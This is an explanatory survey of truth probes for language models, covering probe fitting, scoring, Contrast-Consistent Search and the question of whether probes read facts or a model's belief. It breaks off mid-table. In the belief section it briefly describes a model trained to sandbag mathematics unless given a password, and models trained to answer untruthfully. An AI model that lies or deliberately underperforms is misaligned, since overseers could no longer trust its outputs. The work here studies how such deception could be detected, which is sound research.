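# Whether truth probes read the facts or a language model's own belief

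## What a truth probe is and what it could be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Several research groups built such probes in 2022 and 2023, mostly hoping to detect false outputs. A model can produce a false sentence because it represents the fact incorrectly, or because its instructions or training lead it to contradict a fact it represents correctly. The text often looks the same in both cases. If the internal state contained a usable signal of truth, researchers could check the text against it.

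People supply the labels used to train and score a probe. A high score therefore shows that the probe can reproduce those labels, but not how it does so, which is disputed.

### From a sentence to a vector

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

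Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The earth is round". The activation at "The" is the same whatever follows, and only the activation at "round" can depend on the whole statement. If the model computes whether the statement is true at all, the result can't appear before the last token, which is why most probes read that token.

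Experimental evidence supports the habit of reading a probe at the end of a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B two example statements labelled true or false, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored the activations. Then they copied these one at a time into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards "TRUE". Copies had a marked effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Reading at the end of the statement is still only a rule of thumb, because in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, Marks and Tegmark saw the same pattern for sentences about cities but not for sentences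 about Spanish vocabulary.

There is no comparable argument for which layer to read. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that layers near the input process low-level features while the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, and tested five of the 32 layers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Choices like these tie a finding to the layer that was probed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of this type is well defined only for a stated model, location, dataset and definition of the feature.

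### Fitting the probe

Write h for the activation on a sentence and y for its truth label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The commonest linear probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector with the same number of entries as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability that the sentence is true. Training the probe means adjusting w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training sentences. This penalty is near zero when p is near the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. The language model stays unchanged, and the probe receives only h, not the text.

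The vector w is the probe's truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged.

A simpler recipe needs no optimisation:

w = (mean activation of the true sentences) − (mean activation of the false sentences)

Suppose activations had only two entries, with two true sentences at (5, 1) and (3, 3) and two false ones at (1, 1) and (1, 3). The true mean is (4, 2) and the false mean is (1, 2), so their difference is w = (3, 0). The second entry of w is zero because, although that entry varies from sentence to sentence, its average is the same in both groups. The probe classifies a sentence as true if its activation, minus the overall mean, has a positive dot product with w.

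Marks and Tegmark favour this difference-in-means probe because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model represents some unrelated feature along another direction, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the labels, so it tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The tilted probe classifies well, but w no longer points where the model represents truth. The tilt helps on new sentences of the same sort as the training data, so Marks and Tegmark restore it when classifying those, by correcting for the covariance of the activations. Two probes can therefore be about equally accurate and still pick out different directions, which makes accuracy a poor guide to what the model itself represents.

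Some truth probes are nonlinear, such as Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network with three hidden layers. The argument for using a linear probe is that it can compute very little itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in an easily extracted form. If it fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The activations did encode the board, but by whose pieces were where rather than by color. "True" and "false" are also labels that people chose, and they may not match the distinction a model encodes.

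### Scoring the probe

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of sentences the probe puts on the right side of a threshold such as p = 0.5. Many studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one.

A probe might give three true sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 60%, because the probe gets the sentences at 0.4 and 0.6 wrong. AUROC needs no threshold, so it penalizes a probe less for scores that all run a little high or low.

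Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones cleanly but ranks them in reverse order. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on their negations.

### What a good score leaves open

If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on sentences outside its training data, its output may track whether each sentence is true, some other property that correlates with truth in that dataset, or whether the model believes the sentence.

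Dataset regularities are hard to keep out, even with care. When Marks and Tegmark wrote false sentences about cities, they drew each wrong country in proportion to its frequency among the true sentences, because otherwise ending in "China" might have been a clue to whether a sentence was true. But in their Spanish vocabulary sentences, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that measured only how predictable a sentence is would have done very well on that set.

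A probe can read the facts only through the model's activations, because its only input is h, which depends only on the sentence and the model. It can't tell, except by luck, how a coin landed this morning. But it can pick up information in the activations that correlates with truth, whether or not the model relies on that information. Suppose a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its activations on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may still carry traces of the text it has processed about parliament and embassies in Canberra. A probe fitted on thousands of labelled sentences about other countries might use those traces to classify the sentence as true, even though the model itself gives the wrong capital.

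### Belief, lie and honest error

A model's belief is whatever state of the model represents a statement as true or false and guides what the model does. Researchers have no agreed way to identify that state, so they use behaviour as a stand-in. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answer to factual questions as its belief if nothing presses it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. The researchers ask three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. We can call what this procedure finds the model's default belief.

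A model's ordinary, unpressured answers can be a misleading stand-in for its beliefs. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password its answers are often wrong, and a purely behavioural test might count them as beliefs. Wang and colleagues think the model mostly knows when it is wrong. When they quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether the solutions contained false statements, its judgements reached an AUROC of 0.87. They call this evidence significant but not definitive, and allow that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts.

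A lie is an assertion that the model believes to be false, while an honest error is a false assertion that the model believes. Ren and colleagues also require that the model intend a receiver to accept the statement. Wang and colleagues drop that condition, so by their definition a model that answers "Toronto" when told to get the capital of France wrong has lied without deceiving anyone. The definition without intent is more useful for probes because it picks out the lies that someone could in principle detect from the model alone. Neither definition requires the statement to be actually false.

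Truth and belief can therefore vary independently, and they give four cases. The examples suppose the model that takes Sydney for the capital.

| | The model believes the statement | The model disbelieves the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | "Paris is the capital of France." Facts: true. Belief: true. To assert it is honest and correct. | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Facts: true. Belief: false. To assert it is a lie that happens to be true. |
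| **The statement is false** | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Facts: false. Belief: true. To assert it is an honest error. | "Rome is the capital of France." Facts: false. Belief: false. To assert it is an ordinary lie. |

A probe that reads the facts and a probe that reads the model's belief give the same output on the sentences about France. Their outputs differ on the sentences about Australia, where the model is mistaken. Most test sets contain few such sentences. If the model is mistaken about 50 of 1,000 statements, a probe that reads belief perfectly scores 95% against the truth labels, the same as a probe that reads the facts with a 5% error rate.

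The datasets contain few statements that the model gets wrong, partly by design. Azaria and Mitchell wanted statements based on information in the model's training data. Marks and Tegmark used statements that their models very probably understood, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how much it knows. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and the accuracy of a model's beliefs, so larger models will probably make even fewer mistakes on any fixed list of easy facts.

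A probe may also be reading dataset regularities, which can match either the facts or the model's belief. Because a probe can only label a statement true or false, at least two of these three readings must predict the same label for any statement. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" also occurs near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. A probe that labels the Sydney sentence true could be reading either the model's belief or the word association. Isolating belief requires statements on which the model is mistaken and the likely regularities point towards the facts. A statement is a diagnostic case if the three readings don't all predict the same label, but it can only help decide between readings that predict different labels.

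### What the early papers claimed

The first papers on truth probes make different claims about what a probe reads, often within a few pages. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) moves between "beliefs", "knowledge" and "truth" with little to mark the change. Its aim was to find "what language models know, distinct from what they say", using a probe fitted without truth labels. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that the probe reads something distinct from what the model says. When they placed wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held up. But this result doesn't show whether the probe reads the model's beliefs or the facts, because they, too, measured success against the correct answers.

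Azaria and Mitchell refer to lying in their title and to "the truthfulness of statements" in their abstract. In the body of the paper, they say their classifier extracts the model's "internal belief", because they test it on topics absent from the classifier's training data. Testing on new topics rules out some regularities the classifier might have relied on, but a probe that read the facts would also pass. Marks and Tegmark are more careful. They limit "truth" to the factual truth of simple statements and concede that they can't distinguish it from "commonly believed". Yet they start from the problem of how to determine whether a model believes a statement.

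Bürger and colleagues offer one classifier for both truth and lies, with 94% accuracy on each task. They define lying as knowingly outputting a false statement. This is the "Rome" cell of the table, where fact and belief coincide, so the classifier could succeed there by reading either one. Levinstein and Herrmann had already objected in 2023 that a supervised probe learns primarily to predict the label, and may do so without relying on truth or belief.

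## Why truth labels and logical consistency do not single out belief

Levinstein and Herrmann object to supervised probes because of the sentences needed to train them. The model has to be in a position to know whether each sentence is true, and people have to be able to label it correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann consider labelling the harder part. It rules out "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices", and disputed predictions about what a $15 minimum wage would do to unemployment. The remaining sentences are mostly uncontroversial and easy to look up.

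In datasets like Azaria and Mitchell's, many properties of sentences coincide with truth or nearly do. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven. Some add a condition to truth ("true and commonly believed"), some loosen it ("true or asserted in textbooks"), and some leave it out ("accepted by the scientific community", "believed by person X"). A probe that detected any of the eleven would have scored high on Azaria and Mitchell's datasets.

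A standard example of this problem in machine learning is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the animal is standing on grass or sand. The remedy is to add photos of cows on sand, but this approach only partly works for truth. A researcher can separate "true" from "true and commonly believed" by collecting truths that few people know, but to separate "true" from "true and verifiable" she would need truths that nobody can verify, and nobody could label those. Faulty labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the sentence that humans have five senses, which most people believe but which isn't clearly true. If such a sentence is labeled "true", a probe that reads common belief may match the labels better than one that reads the facts.

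The model's own belief belongs on the list too, because researchers mostly choose sentences that the model probably knows.

The labels are therefore compatible with more than one property that a probe could pick up. This argument doesn't show which one a given probe has picked up, because that depends on what is easy to extract from the activations and on how the probe is trained. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes did badly on negated sentences, which is evidence that they had picked up something other than truth.

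### How a probe can be more accurate than the model

Suppose again that a model is mistaken about 50 of 1,000 statements, so a probe that reads its belief perfectly scores 95%. Suppose also that 40 of the mistakes are popular misconceptions that the model believes, and that its activations carry some trace that distinguishes them from other statements. The model may have processed a lot of text in which the word "myth" appears near these claims, yet still assert them when asked.

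Write b = 1 if the model believes a statement and b = −1 if it disbelieves it. Write m = 1 for a marked misconception and m = 0 for everything else. A linear probe can compute

score = b − 2m

and classify a statement as true if the score is positive. On unmarked statements the probe reproduces the model's belief. On the 40 marked ones the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies them as false, which is correct.

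| | Probe that reads belief (b) | Probe that corrects misconceptions (b − 2m) |
|---|---|---|
| 950 statements the model has right | 950 correct | 950 correct |
| 40 marked misconceptions | 0 correct | 40 correct |
| 10 other mistakes | 0 correct | 0 correct |
| **Accuracy against the truth labels** | 95% | 99% |
| **Agreement with the model's belief** | 100% | 96% |

Probe training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the probe that corrects misconceptions. That probe scores four points higher because it departs from what the model believes. Training the probe doesn't change the model, whose beliefs are still right on 95% of the statements.

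Researchers could instead drop the 50 mistakes from the dataset. Then m is always 0, so the weight on m never affects the output and both probes score 100%. A training procedure that shrinks unneeded weights might well set this one to zero and so happen to produce the probe that reads belief, but researchers could not tell that from the score.

Real probes often show a similar gap. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes models that are perhaps 70% accurate in their answers while a probe on their internal states reaches perhaps 75%. This gap does not by itself show that the model has hidden knowledge on about 5% of the questions and outputs something false anyway. The model in the example above asserts exactly what it believes, and the probe still outscores it by four points.

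Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a man who is rewarded for forecasting stock prices accurately. His only source is his uncle, who is systematically wrong, so he reverses whatever the uncle predicts. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but contradict what the uncle thinks, and the uncle keeps buying stocks according to his own predictions. A probe is in the nephew's position because training penalizes the probe for its errors and leaves the model unchanged. The probe in the table agrees with the model on 960 statements and reverses it on 40. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that informative activations aren't enough for belief, and that the model must also use them. Testing whether it does requires separate experiments.

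The analogy also applies to degrees of confidence. Of the sentences that a well-calibrated probe scores at 0.9, roughly nine in ten are true. The model itself may be certain of any one of these sentences or have no settled view of it.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

If the labels cause the trouble, one could try to do without them, as Burns and colleagues did with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, points out that people can't label the complicated claims a future superhuman system might make, but a method that needs no labels might work on those claims as it does on ordinary ones.

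CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One must be true and the other false. The researchers run the model on both texts and store the activation at the last token of each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the final word.

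The probe has the same form as a logistic regression, but training minimizes a different loss, the sum of two penalties averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is 0 when the probabilities the probe gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 for doing so. If the probe gave 0 to everything, the confidence loss would be 0 but the consistency loss would be 1. Both losses are 0 only when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

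To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻) and gives one answer if the result is above 0.5 and the other if it is below. The losses don't determine which answer is "Yes", because a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group that statement falls into is the false one.

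Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training with the confidence loss pushes a probe's outputs to the extremes, however unsure the model may be. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. At best, CCS can therefore identify which statements a model believes, but not how strongly it believes them.

### The case that truth is easy to find

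Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one of the two options, and a supervised probe was right 83.7% of the time.

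To explain how a method without labels could do this, they argued that truth has a structure that few other features in a model are likely to share, and that it is salient, meaning easy to find in the activations. As evidence, they reported that probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so CCS wasn't merely finding quirks of one dataset. CCS also sometimes worked with a single contrast pair. They found a similar direction without the two losses by taking the differences between paired activations and computing their top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. This reached 70.1% accuracy. They reasoned that the two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true, so the main difference between their activations should have to do with truth.

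The principal component method does nearly as well as CCS without using the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1. This supports the claim that something related to truth is prominent in the activations, but it is a problem for the argument from structure. Most of the accuracy of both methods seems to come from the contrast pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also found that the two methods give the same answers more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

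Burns and colleagues tested prompts containing wrongly answered questions, and UnifiedQA's answers got worse while the probe's did not. This evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, noted that the accuracy of the other five models' answers didn't drop significantly, so there was no misleading effect for their probes to resist. Burns and colleagues themselves reported that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which suggests that UnifiedQA's answers may have got worse because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was imitating errors. They had better evidence that CCS doesn't just recover the model's output. In a test on DeBERTa, they put the answer in the middle of the text rather than at the end, so that the model's output at the last token should have been of little use. On Amazon reviews,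 predictions based on that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate. The activations therefore held information that the output didn't show, but this doesn't establish that DeBERTa believed any of it.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Take any statement x and any property P that a statement can have, such as being commonly believed. For every proposition A, the laws of probability require

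Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1

Let A be "x is true and x has property P". Its negation is "x is false or x lacks property P". Substituting gives

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

A probe that assigns the first of these probabilities to x⁺ and the second to x⁻ therefore has zero consistency loss, just like a probe that reads truth. Levinstein and Herrmann show that the same holds for "x or P(x)".

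This proof allows the probe to treat the two texts differently. If the probe had to detect "true and commonly believed" in both, its two probabilities would not add up to 1 when the truth is unpopular. Both texts would get 0, the true statement because most people reject it and its negation because it is false. But true statements that most people reject are rare in ordinary datasets. When most people hold the right view, exactly one of the two texts is true and commonly believed, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if the probe treats both texts the same way. They also add up to 1 for "believed by person X", as long as X has a firm opinion on every question.

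Farquhar and colleagues proved something more general. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The letter-counting probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

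They also showed that one can change a probe's answers at will without changing its loss. Pick any set of questions and replace p with 1 − p for both texts of each. The sum p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 changes its sign, and squaring removes the sign, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss stays the same too, provided one uses a symmetrical version that treats values near 1 like values near 0. (The original version has a slight bias towards low values, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected in their experiments.)

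These theorems are about which probes would have a low loss if they existed. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from the activations, and training may not find such a probe even if one exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and only experiments can determine that.

### What CCS found in practice

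Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Each contrast pair was a simple sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57%.

The probes' average outputs show why. In the fourth-last layer, a probe gave affirmative sentences 0.990 on average and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each group was true. It had learned to detect negation. The probe in the last layer gave much the same result. The probe in the eighth-last layer had lowered its loss some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

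Subtracting each group's average was supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from separating the groups by their averages. But the probes with these outputs had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that a better way of normalizing the activations probably exists. The type of model may also explain some of the failure. LLaMA generates text from left to right, and CCS had one of its weakest results, about 62%, on GPT-J, the only model of that type in Burns and colleagues' study.

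Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three of the datasets and one of the models, T5-11B, that Burns and colleagues had used. They also tested a version of T5 trained to follow instructions and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared CCS with two other methods that need no labels, principal components and a clustering algorithm, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

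In one experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each film-review prompt. Without the added words, three unsupervised methods, CCS and two simpler ones, could tell positive reviews from negative ones well using Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained their sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent feature. On a task about the topics of short texts, however, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with the added word, and the two simpler methods kept finding the right answer.

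Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more natural test than adding "Banana" to the end of the text. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at classifying the reviews' sentiment. The prompt ended with a proposed answer, "positive" or "negative", so the probes may only have detected whether this word matched the one in Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this simpler explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's belief.

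Another experiment removed that clue by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text after three examples answered by Alice. In the altered version, the examples described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points, so the same activations and loss could produce either kind of probe.

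The experiment shows that a probe can have a low CCS loss and match a character's answers when those differ from the facts. It doesn't show that CCS confuses Alice's belief with the model's. The prompt's last line reports what Alice "says", and given the examples, that report is accurate if it has her naming the wrong topic. A probe that detected whether the text as a whole was accurate would therefore give the same answers. The prompt also says that Alice knows the right topic and avoids it on purpose, so her answers aren't her beliefs.

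Small changes in prompt wording also affect the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did badly with a plain prompt to Chinchilla but better with an instruction to interpret each question literally and research it carefully. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. This may not hold for CCS, because Burns and colleagues had said that it requires a model that is actively evaluating whether its input is true, and an instruction to be careful might bring that about. But CCS has no principled way to choose the prompt, and picking the one with the highest accuracy requires truth labels, which CCS was meant to avoid.

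### More sentences, more constraints

One natural reply is that a statement and its negation are too small a set. Truth also has to respect "and", "or" and "if", and fewer impostors might survive if a probe had to be consistent across many related sentences. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, worked out how to measure this. They count a set of probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The incoherence of any other set is its distance from the nearest coherent one:

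incoherence(q) = the minimum of L(p, q) over all coherent p

Here q is the list of probabilities that the probe outputs and L measures how far it is from p. If L adds up 2(p − q)² over a statement and its negation, the incoherence is exactly the consistency loss of CCS. Hess and Levine propose extending it to many related statements, several phrasings of each, and probes at several layers. The probe would then also have to satisfy rules such as

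Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

These rules do eliminate some candidates. Suppose Ann believes both A and B, Bob believes only A, and Carol believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only Ann believes "A and B". A probe that read majority opinion would classify A as true, B as true, and "A and B" as false, and the extended loss would penalize this inconsistency.

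However many consistency rules one adds, things other than the model's beliefs will still satisfy them. Ten logically independent statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination determines the truth of every sentence built from the ten with "and", "or" and "not". The results are always coherent, and they are also fully confident, since every probability is 0 or 1. One combination matches the facts. If the model is mistaken about any of the ten statements, a different combination matches its beliefs, and others match the contents of an old textbook or the opinions of a consistent but misinformed person. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point when they write that even the full axioms of probability "will not come close to isolating truth".

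The extra consistency rules could even favor a probe that doesn't track the model's beliefs. Those beliefs may sometimes conflict, as people's do, while a textbook's claims may all be consistent. The probe with the lowest incoherence would then be one that tracks the textbook's claims. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem particularly with capable models, because they can simulate other people's beliefs, which will satisfy the same consistency rules.

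### Few candidates, or a simplest one

Burns anticipated that CCS might find "what a human would say" rather than what the model believes. He argued that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It might be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but probably not whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt was about him. Researchers could then find all these features by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for one unrelated to those already found, and use further constraints to identify the model's belief. Farquhar and colleagues dispute that the number is small. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

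Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran the repeated search that Burns had in mind. He trained a CCS probe, then trained another with a direction at right angles to the first, and continued for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly; for UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction of the model's beliefs, and that choosing among them and their combinations would take much more information than Burns had hoped.

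Burns replied under the post that he had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that he was interested in how many of the directions were functionally different. If all 20 sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups, they are equivalent for his purposes. Roger's own results support this to some extent. When he removed the direction between the average true and average false activation, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%, so the 20 probes were evidently using parts of the same information rather than 20 separate features. Two probes that are each 91% accurate must also agree on at least 82% of the questions. But these were questions on which a supervised probe could reach at least 90% accuracy, and on most of them the facts, the model's belief and common opinion probably coincide. Agreement on these questions therefore doesn't show whether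 the probes would still agree where those three differ.

Training might still find truth first if truth is the most prominent or the simplest feature. Roger found that untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when he could choose which side counted as true. Burns saw this as further evidence that accurate directions are salient. But Roger also found that trained CCS probes often violated the consistency rule on new questions. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Their accuracy on those questions therefore can't come from a feature that reliably obeys the rule.

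The best support for the hope comes from models with additional training. Distractions had less effect on probes of the version of T5 trained to follow instructions. These probes reliably followed Alice's opinion only after it was repeated several times, and the anti-capitalist examples had no visible effect on their accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) trained models to give untruthful answers in certain contexts, and found that probes on the middle layers, including some fitted without labels, carried over well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. So the activations can contain a feature that stays close to the truth when the output does not, and a method without labels can sometimes find that feature.

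That feature is easy to find, but it may not be the model's belief. Burns himself guessed in 2022 that language models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a separate representation of what the model itself takes to be true would appear in future, superhuman models. If he was right, the simplest truth-like feature in the models he and his colleagues tested represented human opinion.

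## Transfer to negated sentences, new topics and new wording

A probe that relies on a regularity in its training sentences should do worse on sentences that lack it. Researchers test for this by training a probe on one set of labelled sentences and scoring it on another without retraining. The new sentences may be about a different topic, contain the word "not", or come from a different kind of task, and each change tests for different regularities.

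Suppose a probe learns to label a sentence true when the things it names often occur together in ordinary text, as "Tripoli" and "Libya" do, because this is usually the case in true training sentences. The probe will score about 50% on a test set where such associations are unrelated to truth, and below 50% if they go along with falsehood. A score well below 50% is therefore good evidence that the probe has picked up something that reverses between the two sets. A badly placed threshold can't explain such a score, because when half the sentences are true, a probe that ranks every true sentence above every false one scores at least 50% wherever the threshold is.

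### From one topic to another

Azaria and Mitchell tested whether their probes transfer to new topics using 6,084 statements, roughly half of them true, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7b for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the results as fairly impressive, and got similar ones when they rebuilt the experiment for LLaMA 30b with an extra set of statements about capitals. Their last-layer probes were right on 72% of the statements about animals and companies, 83% of the scientific facts and 87% of the statements about cities. They reached 97% on capitals, but that set overlaps heavily with the one about cities. All these figures are slightly high because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer.

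This result is evidence against the probe relying on clues specific to one topic, such as a country that appears mostly in false sentences, but not against it relying on clues that all the topics share. Nearly all the sentences were short and affirmative, and true sentences of that kind tend to name things that belong together, whether the topic is cities or chemical elements. A probe that detected only this association could have passed the test.

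### Adding "not"

Negation can separate truth from association because it changes whether a sentence is true but not which things it names. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" is true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false. Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the scientific facts and some of the statements about companies, and used the negated sentences to test probes trained on affirmative sentences about the other topics. They then trained new probes on all seven affirmative sets plus the negated sentences from one of the two topics, and tested them on the negated sentences from the other.

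| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

When the training data contained no negations, five of the six accuracies on negated sentences were below 0.5. A probe that ignored "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same label, so it would be right about the negation exactly when it was wrong about the original. In the last layer, its accuracy on negated facts would be about 1 − 0.826 = 0.174. The actual accuracy was 0.408, so "not" changed some of the outputs, but too few for the probe to label most negated facts correctly.

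Training on other negations raised every score, but none went above 0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences like those in their training data. The results with extra training are harder to interpret, because those probes had also trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence. A flexible probe might learn that sentences about the earth orbiting the sun are labeled "true", and then give the same label to the negation. The additional affirmative sentences could therefore have offset what the probes learned from the 550 negated sentences about companies.

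### Two directions for truth

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for why probes fail on negations. They collected affirmative sentences on six topics, negated each one with "not", and modelled the activation a on a sentence as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity, τ is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for all topics, and Bürger and colleagues fitted them to the activations by least squares. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

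Substituting the four combinations of τ and p gives

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | μ + t_G + t_P | μ − t_G − t_P |
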